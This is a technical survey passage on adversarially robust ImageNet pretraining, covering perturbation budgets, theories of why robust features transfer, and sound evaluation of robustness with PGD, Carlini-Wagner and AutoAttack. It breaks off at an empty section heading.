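A budget is hard to interpret without the image size at which it applies. Enlarging a perturbed 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by repeating pixels turns each altered value into a 7 × 7 block of copies. The sum of squared changes grows by a factor of 49, so the ℓ2 size of the perturbation grows by a factor of √49 = 7. The ℓ∞ size stays the same because no single value changes by more than before. Smoother enlargement, such as the bilinear interpolation that Utrera and colleagues used, multiplies the ℓ2 size by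 at most 7.

An ℓ2 budget of 3 at 224 × 224 corresponds to about 0.43 on the original 32 × 32 CIFAR image. Comparing the budget of 3 directly with a budget of 0.5 from a paper that trains on 32 × 32 images would make the ImageNet backbone look about seven times more robust than it is.

Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 depends on the number of values d in the image. If an attacker changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget, the perturbation reaches its greatest possible length:

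$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_\infty \sqrt{d}$$

| ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 size at 224 × 224 × 3 | Largest ℓ2 size at 32 × 32 × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 1.7 |

These are upper limits, and a perturbation within the ℓ2 limit can still exceed the ℓ∞ budget. For example, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.02 that changes only one colour value exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (about 0.016).

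The same ℓ∞ budget also allows stronger attacks on larger images, because the attacker can change more pixel values. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) lowers the attack budget to 1/255 for its ImageNet model, citing the higher input resolution. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) keeps a budget of 8/255 but runs the attack at the target dataset's own resolution, 32 × 32 for CIFAR. Robust accuracies from the two studies can be compared only after accounting for these differences in budget and resolution.

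### ℓ2 or ℓ∞ pretraining

Utrera and colleagues conclude that ℓ2 pretraining transfers better than ℓ∞ pretraining. With three blocks retrained, their ℓ2 ε = 3 backbone has the highest clean accuracy of their three robust backbones in 49 of 60 combinations of dataset and training-set size. The ℓ∞ 8/255 backbone leads in seven and the ℓ∞ 4/255 backbone in four. Most margins are small. With 3,200 training images, the ℓ2 backbone beats the 4/255 backbone by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100, but by 4.0 on SVHN.

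Comparing one ℓ2 budget (ε = 3) with two ℓ∞ budgets (ε = 4/255 and 8/255) cannot settle which norm is better, because 3 may be closer to the best ℓ2 value than 4/255 or 8/255 is to the best ℓ∞ value. A fair comparison would tune ε separately under each norm, and results from Salman and colleagues make this possible for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For linear probes on ResNet-50, the best ℓ2 backbone reaches 94.77% on CIFAR-10 and 79.43% on CIFAR-100, while the best ℓ∞ backbones reach 93.68% and 77.17%.

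Those gaps of 1.1 and 2.3 points favour ℓ2, but the standard backbone, which uses neither norm, also scores about 1.5 and 2.4 points higher in the ℓ2 experiments than in the ℓ∞ ones. Some difference between the runs, rather than the norm, could therefore explain both gaps. After full fine-tuning, the best ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results are within 0.2 points of each other on both datasets.

The norm matters less than the budget for clean accuracy, at least on small images. Someone who already has a suitable ℓ∞ backbone has little reason to replace it just to change norms.

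### Does CIFAR need a small or a large budget?

Utrera and colleagues recommend a smaller ε for CIFAR than for their other datasets, while Salman and colleagues find that CIFAR needs a larger ε than most of their other datasets. Much of this conflict arises because the two groups compared CIFAR with different datasets.

The smaller budget Utrera and colleagues mean is ℓ∞ 4/255, which did better on CIFAR than 8/255. Both are large compared with the budgets in the ℓ2 sweep, which starts at 0.01. Utrera and colleagues' other four datasets have images as small as CIFAR's but less like ImageNet. On one of them, the house-number dataset SVHN, 8/255 beats 4/255 at every training-set size. Salman and colleagues, by contrast, compared CIFAR mostly with full-size photographs. The two papers' findings fit one ordering, in which photographs of pets and birds need the smallest budgets, CIFAR needs larger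 ones, and house numbers need the largest.

Results differ on how much accuracy drops on CIFAR when the budget rises from 4/255 to 8/255. With 3,200 training images from CIFAR-100, Utrera and colleagues measured 55.79% accuracy at 4/255 and 51.34% at 8/255. In the linear probes by Salman and colleagues, accuracy fell only from 77.17% to 76.70% on CIFAR-100 and rose slightly on CIFAR-10.

The backbones may be the reason. Moving from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers ImageNet accuracy by 14.5 points for the ResNet-50s that Utrera and colleagues used, but by only 9.3 points for the others. A weaker 8/255 backbone would make the larger budget look worse than it is. This is only a plausible guess, because the two groups also updated different weights and used different amounts of data. Still, ε alone does not fully describe a backbone, and two downloads with the same ε can transfer differently.

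### Beyond classification and ResNets

Small budgets also did best on object detection and semantic segmentation. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) took ResNet-50s pretrained at ℓ2 budgets (ε) of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5 and fully fine-tuned them for both tasks. Scores on clean images fell as ε grew.

All of these sweeps use convolutional networks. Some recent studies instead vary the budget during adversarial fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* does so on Caltech-256, with full fine-tuning, linear probing and an intermediate method that updates only the bias terms. *AGFT* (2026) adversarially fine-tunes the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, on ImageNet at ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. It then measures clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet and 14 other datasets without further training.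 *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) changes the budget within a single fine-tuning run.

These experiments concern how strongly to attack a model during adaptation, which is a separate choice from the pretraining budget. For a robust vision transformer, the best budgets found for ResNets are starting points for a search. Even among ResNets, larger models tolerate larger budgets than small ones, so there is no good reason to expect a different architecture to have the same best value.

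### Choosing for clean accuracy

An engineer who wants only clean accuracy can treat ε like any other training setting and choose whatever value scores best on held-out images.

1. Decide whether the backbone will stay frozen. Run the comparison in the mode that the final system will use, because the winner under linear probing may lose under full fine-tuning.
2. Look at the original images before any resizing. For sharp photographs at least 224 pixels wide, try ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. For small or blurred images, or ones very unlike ImageNet, try 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5.
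3. Tune the learning rate separately for each backbone, including the standard one, and compare them on a validation set with several random seeds.
4. If the best budget is the largest one tried, test the next one up. If the leaders differ by less than the spread between seeds, take the standard backbone when it is among them, since it comes in far more architectures.
5. Use the test set once, for the backbone already chosen.

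### Choosing for robustness

Choosing the budget by clean accuracy does not work for someone who expects attacks, because the budget chosen this way may offer almost no protection. On Pets, the ResNet-50 probe with the best clean accuracy uses an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.03, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can make a change 200 times as long in ℓ2 norm.

The pretraining budget matters most when the backbone stays frozen. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) concludes that adversarial linear probing gets its robustness from pretraining, while methods that update more of the network get most of theirs from adversarial fine-tuning.

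Clean accuracy caps robust accuracy, so a larger pretraining budget is not always safer. A linear probe on the ε = 5 ResNet-50 has only 30.95% clean accuracy on Birdsnap, so its robust accuracy can't exceed that, however stable its features are.

1. Fix the attack's norm and budget, and the image size at which the attacker acts. If the attacker edits a 32 × 32 file with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the change can reach 3.5 once the system enlarges the image to 224 × 224.
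2. Shortlist backbones pretrained under the same norm, with budgets just below, near and above the converted value. In this example, those are the ℓ2 backbones at 3 and 5, with 1 as a cheaper comparison in lost accuracy.
3. Set the lowest clean accuracy that the application can accept, transfer each backbone in the intended mode, and discard any that fall short on validation images.
4. Attack all the remaining models with the same method and the budget from step 1. Testing each model at its own pretraining budget would give the ones with small budgets an easier test.
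5. Choose the model with the highest robust accuracy. If none is robust enough, move to adversarial fine-tuning and choose its training budget on the validation set too, starting from the budget in step 1.

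## Why robust features might transfer better

When only the final layer is trained on the new task, a ResNet-50 adversarially pretrained with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 3 beats a standard one by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 8 on Pets. Any explanation of why robust features transfer has to account for both results. It also has to explain why image resolution matters so much and why the advantage nearly disappears when the whole network is fine-tuned. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which overlap more than they conflict. The main experiments behind them date from 2019 to 2021 and use ResNets.

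### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

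$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

A robust feature still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified images but no longer correlates with it under attack. Standard training teaches a model to use any feature that lowers the loss. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features because an attacker can manipulate them to make the model misclassify an image.

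Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10 to show that both kinds exist. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until a robust network computed nearly the same features for both. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. A new network trained on the adjusted images in the standard way, without adversarial examples, had good clean accuracy on the original test set and a fair amount of robustness. When they used a standard network to build the images instead, the new network also had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

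They also perturbed each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that wrong class for training. To a person, the dataset looks mislabelled. A network trained on it still classified the original test images well, so the faint patterns added by the perturbations must carry real information about the classes.

Utrera and colleagues apply this idea to transfer, suggesting that adversarial training keeps the features that do not depend on quirks of the source dataset. If so, a standard backbone should do better on tasks close to the source, where the quirks still help. Terzi and colleagues tested a very close task by pretraining on CIFAR-10 and transferring to similar images from ImageNet. The standard backbone scored 84% and the robust one 80%.

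That result fits the argument, but the argument assumes that fragile features are specific to their source dataset. Ilyas and colleagues show that such features work on new images from the same dataset, but not whether they work on other datasets. A more direct test would pretrain a backbone on the dataset that looks mislabelled, so that it learns mainly fragile features, and measure how well it transfers.

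### Turning features back into images

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial training as a prior, a preference that the designer builds into learning. Small perturbations to a photograph do not change what a person sees in it, so a network trained to ignore them may come to use features similar to those used in human vision.

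Their main evidence is representation inversion, which searches for an image with a given set of features. Let R(x) be the features of image x. The search starts from one image, x₁, and changes its pixels until its features match those of a target, x₂:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

Modifying an image x₁ to match the features of another image x₂ in a standard ResNet-50 produces an image that still looks like x₁, even though its features nearly equal those of x₂. With a robust ResNet-50, the result looks like x₂. The robust network also gives this result for photographs of classes absent from the training data and for structured random patterns. Its features come close to the target's only after a change to the image much larger than the perturbation budget used in training, so the effect extends well beyond that budget.

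Inversion suggests that robust features may transfer better because they record what an image looks like, including aspects that the ImageNet labels do not require. This would give a new final layer more information, but the layer must also be able to use it. A linear classifier on raw pixels does badly on photographs, even though raw pixels allow perfect reconstruction.

More robustness does not always improve inversion either. Terzi and colleagues trained ResNet-18s at several budgets and found that reconstruction was best at an intermediate ε, while larger budgets removed details. Transfer accuracy on Aircraft also peaks at an intermediate budget, though they did not check whether the two optima coincide.

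*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik et al., 2026) disputes the claim about human vision as well.

### Shape instead of texture

Standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, whereas people mostly recognise objects by shape. Stylized ImageNet separates the two by repainting ImageNet photographs in the styles of paintings, which preserves outlines but scrambles textures. Utrera and colleagues used this dataset to compare a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially pretrained with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 3.

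| Test images | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 57.90% |
| Stylized ImageNet, no further training | 11.4% | 20.1% |
| Stylized ImageNet, after fine-tuning | 36.1% | 64.2% |

Without further training, the robust network keeps about 35% of its ImageNet accuracy on the repainted images, and the standard network keeps about 15%. The gap after fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the paper's text describes retraining only the final layer, while the table's caption mentions three blocks. If only the final layer changed, the robust features themselves must contain much more about shape, but if three blocks did, part of the gap could reflect how quickly each network adapts.

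Utrera and colleagues found that robust backbones outperformed standard ones on Caltech-101 photographs blurred by lowering the resolution or filtering out high frequencies. Both changes damage texture, so this result also suggests that robust features rely less on it.

Shape bias alone does not explain why adversarially robust networks transfer better. Salman and colleagues pretrained networks on Stylized ImageNet, whose repainted images also discourage reliance on texture, and found that these networks transferred less accurately than robust ones on every dataset they compared. The test is imperfect because the networks trained on repainted images may also have suffered from seeing too few ordinary photographs.

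A network can also be biased toward shape without being more robust. Utrera and colleagues used three-step PGD to attack three ResNet-50s on ImageNet images, all trained without adversarial examples. At the smaller of two perturbation budgets, the network trained on ImageNet scored 52.1%, the one trained on Stylized ImageNet, which encourages shape bias, scored 39.6%, and the one trained on both scored 53.9%. The low score of the network trained only on Stylized ImageNet may partly reflect lower clean accuracy, which the comparison leaves out.

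The texture dataset DTD is a rough test of whether robust backbones lose texture information, and the results don't clearly show that they do. ResNet-50 does best on DTD with a perturbation budget of 0.1 or less, as expected if larger budgets erase texture, but the same is true on Food and on the scene dataset SUN397.

### Which training images matter most

An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more. It needs the gradients of the loss on the two images with respect to the weights, g_train and g_test, and the matrix H of second derivatives of the average training loss:

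$$I(x_{\text{train}}, x_{\text{test}}) = -\,g_{\text{train}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}$$

Utrera and colleagues retrained three blocks of a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, then ranked the training images by their influence on each test image. The most influential image matched the test image's class 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. At least three of the top five images matched the class in 77.3% and 53.8% of cases, respectively. For a test photograph of a blue car, the most influential image was a similar blue car for the robust network and a red truck for the standard one.

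The two networks differ by only about 4 points in test accuracy, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap in matching labels. Utrera and colleagues conclude that the robust network links each image to others that look like it and show the same kind of thing, and that this partly explains why it transfers better.

However, the calculation is sensitive to numerical error. Inverting H magnifies errors in its smallest singular values, and the calculation retains every value above 10⁻²⁰, where rounding error can easily dominate. The experiment also covers only CIFAR-10, where the robust backbone transfers better. Repeating it on Pets would show whether the matching rate falls when transfer accuracy does. If the robust network still had the higher matching rate there, matching could not explain why a backbone transfers well.

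### Less information about the source task

Terzi and colleagues argue that adversarial training reduces the "effective information" in a network's features, meaning the information that survives the random noise of training. This appears to contradict inversion, the reconstruction of images from their features, which suggests that robust features retain almost everything about an image. According to the information bottleneck theory of learning, good features discard whatever the task does not need. Terzi and colleagues reconcile the two by arguing that details can remain in the features without affecting the classifier's decision.

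Their argument uses Fisher information, which here measures how sharply the features respond to small changes in the pixels. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, the largest possible shift in the features' distribution is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1$$

Here z stands for the features, KL measures how much two distributions differ, and λ₁ is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Adversarial training lowers λ₁. Training with random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbations only lowers the average sensitivity over all directions, so the most sensitive directions can stay sensitive.

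This agrees with Utrera and colleagues' comparison of backbones pretrained with different perturbations at the same ℓ2 limit of 3. Backbones pretrained with a one-step attack transferred nearly as well as those pretrained with a 20-step attack, and both transferred better than those pretrained with random noise.

Terzi and colleagues also found that, in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, increasing ε let the weights vary more without harming the loss. They take this to mean that the weights hold less information about the source dataset, so the features should depend less on it and transfer better to distant tasks. Robust backbones' better results on tasks far from ImageNet fit this prediction.

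Storing less about the source dataset cannot be enough for good transfer, because a network with random weights stores nothing about ImageNet and is a poor starting point for most tasks. The theory therefore needs an account of which information is worth keeping. It also does not predict how large the benefit should be. Terzi and colleagues themselves observe that features good for reconstructing an image may still be poorly organised for a new task. In their plots of CIFAR-10 features, the classes overlap more as ε grows.

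### A model simple enough to solve

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, give a mathematical proof that adversarial pretraining can help a linear probe. Their setting has T source tasks, each with two classes, y = −1 and y = +1. An input x in task t is a list of p numbers:

$$x = y\,\mu_t + \eta, \qquad \mu_t = B\,a_t$$

The vector μₜ separates the two classes, and η is random noise. The matrix B has p rows and r perpendicular columns of length one, with r much smaller than p. All the source tasks and the new task share B, so every useful signal lies in the same r-dimensional space, which pretraining has to find. The length of aₜ sets the strength of the signal in task t, while the noise is about equally strong everywhere.

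The network is linear, and the loss for task t is −y⟨β, x⟩, where β is a weight vector of length at most one.

1. Let μ̂ₜ be the average of yx over the training examples. Standard training chooses the weight vector of length one that points along μ̂ₜ.
2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε adds ε‖β‖ to the loss. Adversarial training therefore gives the same answer as standard training when μ̂ₜ is longer than ε, and a weight vector of zero when it is shorter. In effect, it drops every task whose signal is weaker than the budget.
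3. The learner puts the T weight vectors side by side in a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the r directions that best summarise them. These directions are its estimate of the shared space.
4. Noise distorts the direction of μ̂ₜ less when the signal is strong. Removing the weak tasks therefore leaves cleaner vectors, and a more accurate estimate of the space.
5. The learner freezes this space and fits only the new task's final layer within it.

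With at least n examples per source task, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic term, the bounds on the error in the estimated space are

$$\text{standard: } r\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{nT}}\right), \qquad \text{adversarial: } \frac{r}{\alpha_T}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{nT}}\right)$$

where α_T is the signal strength of the strong tasks, which must grow with the number of tasks. The proof also needs a fixed share of tasks to be strong, a budget between the weak and strong signals, and strong tasks that together cover all r directions. If every task has about the same signal strength, adversarial training brings no such improvement, because standard training already comes close to the best possible error.

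In this model, a backbone can get worse at its source task and better at new ones because the classifiers for the weak source tasks become useless while the shared space improves. The model also suggests that robust pretraining should fail when a new task depends on directions that only the weak source tasks reveal, because adversarial training removes them. The subtle differences between dog breeds could be an example, although Deng and colleagues do not test this.

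A second theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training shrinks every coordinate of μ̂ₜ towards zero by ε and sets those smaller than ε to zero, which removes noise if only about s of the p coordinates matter. This replaces p in the error bound with s², so the method helps when s is much smaller than √p. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √p is about 388, and few photographic classes differ in so few pixel values. Deng and colleagues point out that images can become sparse after a suitable transformation, but an ℓ∞ limit on pixels is not equivalent to one on the transformed values.

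The theory also differs from ImageNet pretraining in that it combines separate linear classifiers, whereas ImageNet pretraining fits one nonlinear network to 1,000 classes at once. In the ℓ2 model, discarding the weak tasks could give the same benefit without any attack. The theory compares two upper bounds, so it shows that adversarial training has the better guarantee but doesn't prove that standard training must do worse.

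Their experiments with real networks show a gain but do not isolate this mechanism. With 10% of ImageNet as the source, adversarial pretraining at an ℓ2 budget of 1 raised linear-probing accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 62.6% on CIFAR-100. Adding the other 90% with labels predicted by a network raised the robust model's accuracy to 87.8% and 69.5%. The theory predicts that both adversarial pretraining and the added data should help, but so do most other explanations of the CIFAR gains.

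### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that adversarial examples arise because standard training adds small "dense mixtures" to the network's hidden weights. These mixtures make a unit that mainly detects one pattern also respond weakly to many others, and a small perturbation can exploit many of these weak responses at once. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves purer features.

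Standard training can provably leave a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, vulnerable to small perturbations. Adversarial training provably protects such a network against any perturbation of the same size, even when the training uses a simple gradient attack.

Purer features might be easier for a new final layer to combine, so purification might improve transfer. But the theorem is about robustness on the original task. Connecting it to transfer would require measuring how mixed the weights are in several backbones and checking whether the purer ones do better on new tasks, including Pets and Birdsnap.

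### Resolution and full fine-tuning

Standard backbones' reliance on texture most directly explains the effect of resolution, since they lose much more accuracy than robust ones when photographs lose their fine detail. It also explains why the robust backbone did poorly on the original Pets photographs, where coat texture helps to tell breeds apart.

Fragile features would explain this equally well if they lie mostly in fine detail, but their definition does not require that. Distance from the source task is still a partial explanation, and the transfers from CIFAR-100 support it. Neither the solvable model nor feature purification predicts anything specific about resolution.

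The small gains under full fine-tuning do not help to choose between the explanations, because an advantage in the pretrained features should shrink once training can change them, whatever made those features better. An intermediate experiment by Terzi and colleagues is more informative. They transferred ResNet-50s from ImageNet in three ways, one of which retrained the final layer and all the batch-normalisation layers but left the convolutional filters frozen. The table shows the lead, in percentage points, of the robust backbone pretrained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

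| Downstream task | Final layer and the batch normalisation before it | Final layer and all batch normalisation | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | +26.44 | +0.94 | +0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | +13.46 | +3.88 | +1.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | +9.06 | +2.57 | +0.89 |
| Cars | −9.65 | −6.38 | −1.87 |
| Indoor scenes | −9.78 | −3.51 | −4.78 |
| Dogs | −22.14 | −12.77 | −7.12 |

On SVHN, retraining batch normalisation throughout the network raises the standard backbone's accuracy from 50.46% to 91.30%, nearly closing the gap with the robust backbone. The standard filters could therefore support the new task once training had rescaled and shifted the signals between them. This counts against the idea that standard pretraining destroys the information SVHN needs. Robust features may instead need less adjustment.

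The adjustment needs data, however. When Utrera and colleagues used only 400 of SVHN's more than 73,000 training images, the robust backbone was still 25 points ahead after they retrained three whole blocks of each network.

The robust backbone's losses persist more than its gains when all weights are retrained. It leads by less than 2 points on SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets but trails by 7 on Dogs. Robust pretraining may have removed fine detail that is hard to relearn. The gap on Dogs could also be due to the amount of data, since Dogs has only 12,000 training images and the CIFAR datasets have 50,000 each.

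This suggests a comparison that an engineer with small or unusual images could run with little compute before switching backbones. The engineer could retrain the standard backbone's batch-normalisation layers along with its final layer, then check whether it performs as well as the robust one.

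## Testing whether a transferred model is robust

Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass over the test images, but measuring robust accuracy takes a search. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier c labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Nobody can try every perturbation, so testers run an attack such as PGD and count the images the model still gets right. Some of those images may have an adversarial perturbation that the attack missed, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

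A sound test of a transferred model goes in this order:

1. Fix the norm and ε according to what an attacker could do, and use them for every model in the comparison.
2. Fix the image size at which the attacker acts.
3. Attack the whole adapted model, including any resizing, the backbone and the new final layer.
4. Run several strong attacks that work in different ways, and count an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them.
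5. Report clean and robust accuracy on the same images, along with the attacks, norm, ε and image size.

Step 3 rules out testing only with perturbations made for the backbone alone, although these are a real threat. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studies models built on public backbones trained on unlabelled images. The thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in these experiments, an attacker with only the backbone did better than one with no access to the model and nearly as well as one with full access. Keeping the final layer secret therefore gives little protection, but a tester who has the whole model should use all of it to make the perturbations.

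### A deeper head that looked robust

Shafahi and colleagues obtained false robustness when they put deeper heads, with up to five hidden layers of 2,048 units, on frozen ImageNet backbones and trained the heads on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. With a standard backbone, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose as they added layers.

| Hidden layers in the head | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% |
| 1 | 0.03% |
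| 2 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.31% |
| 5 | 6.61% |

Neither the backbone nor the head had been trained on adversarial examples, so the model had no obvious source of robustness. Shafahi and colleagues then attacked it using Carlini and Wagner's loss, and accuracy fell to 0.00%, which showed that PGD had failed to find adversarial perturbations that existed.

The likely cause is the softmax function, which turns the network's scores z into probabilities p. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

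$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

A head that fits its training data perfectly tends to give the correct class a very high score. As p_y approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, and so does every term in the gradient. With two classes, the gradient is the wrong class's probability times the difference between the two score gradients. That probability is 0.12 when the correct score leads by 2, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when it leads by 20, and about 10⁻⁸⁷ when it leads by 200. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the last value to zero.

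Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient moves a pixel value by a full step. But a gradient of exactly zero has no sign and leaves the pixel value unchanged, so the attack can stall even when a small change would flip the label.

The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the softmax by comparing the scores directly:

$$\mathrm{CW}=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$$

This loss is positive when the model is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the model grows more confident. When Shafahi and colleagues used it to attack heads of different depths on a robust backbone, the models stayed robust at every depth. Adding layers can still reduce robustness. *ProFeAT* (2024), which uses robust backbones pretrained without labels, reports lower robust accuracy with a two-layer head than with a linear one.

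### Gradient masking

The deeper head is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but gradients no longer help an attack find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes it as a strong warning sign when an attack without access to gradients succeeds where gradient attacks fail. Testers can also divide all the scores by a positive constant and repeat the attack. The division cannot change any predicted label, so a large drop in robust accuracy means that the original attack had numerical trouble. Testers can also raise ε until the attacker can replace the whole image. If accuracy still stays well above zero, the attack is not working.

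Passing such checks does not prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs researchers commonly look for do not catch every case of gradient obfuscation.

### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame PGD's failures on its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and criticise papers that rely on PGD alone. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks whose settings the user does not have to tune:

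- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** adjusts its steps in the same way but pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides a difference between scores by another such difference, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
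- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the model's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Different attacks fool the model on different images, so the combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack. On one CIFAR-10 model, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, and the four together reduced it to 29.35%.

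Different attacks can give very different accuracies for the same model. Another CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that involve no randomness and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. For an adversarially trained ImageNet model at ℓ∞ 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 33.38% to 27.6%.

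Transferred models also show a gap. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adversarially fine-tuned all the weights of a robust ResNet-50, then attacked the resulting model with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Downstream task | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% | 52.24% | 48.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 28.52% | 23.47% |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90% | 48.37% | 43.85% |
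| CUB200 (birds) | 65.74% | 26.60% | 22.82% |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.09% | 19.80% | 12.30% |

On Dogs, robust accuracy is more than a third lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The choice of attack can also change which method scores higher. On CUB200, a fine-tuning method that Liu and colleagues propose beats ordinary adversarial fine-tuning by 2.64 points under PGD but trails it by 0.49 points under AutoAttack.

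AutoAttack gives an upper estimate of a model's robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. Other attacks sometimes lower the accuracy further, so the RobustBench leaderboard lists the best known estimate for each model beside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains. AutoAttack is still used for newer models, such as the versions of CLIP tested at a budget of 1/255 in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026).

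The default settings target nine wrong classes, so they need adjusting for downstream tasks with fewer than ten classes; a six-class task has only five wrong ones. The targeted DLR loss needs at least four class scores, so for tasks with two or three classes, the Carlini-Wagner loss is a simple replacement.

### When better classification looks like robustness

Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 images. Model A labels 600 correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 300 of those. Model B labels 800 correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 400 of those.

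| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 30% | 40% |
| Gap (clean minus robust) | 30 points | 40 points |
| Ratio (robust divided by clean) | 50% | 50% |

Model B's robust accuracy is 10 points higher than Model A's because it classifies more clean images correctly. The attack breaks half of the correctly classified images for both models. Judged by the gap between clean and robust accuracy, Model B looks less robust than Model A.

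Robustness measures can conflict in real comparisons too. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* reports results for a robust ImageNet backbone transferred to Intel Image, a dataset of scenes. Linear probing gets 91.2% clean and 85.3% robust accuracy, while full fine-tuning gets 93.9% and 85.8%. Fine-tuning has slightly higher robust accuracy, but linear probing has a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy (5.9 points against 8.1) and a higher ratio of robust to clean accuracy (93.5% against 91.4%).

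Robust accuracy is usually the most relevant measure for choosing a model to deploy against attacks, because it counts correct answers under attack. The ratio helps explain where a change came from. Both the gap and the ratio can mislead on their own, since a model that gives every image the same label has a gap of zero and a ratio of 100%. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares backbones by how far attacks lower their performance, and these drops have to be read alongside the clean accuracies.

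Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own results. When they fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-100 model on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for changing its features, PGD accuracy was 18.62%, compared with 17.70% for a frozen backbone. Clean accuracy also rose, from 72.05% to 73.39%. If the ratio of PGD accuracy to clean accuracy had stayed the same, that rise alone would have brought PGD accuracy to 18.03%, accounting for about a third of the PGD gain.

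### Frozen weights with moving statistics

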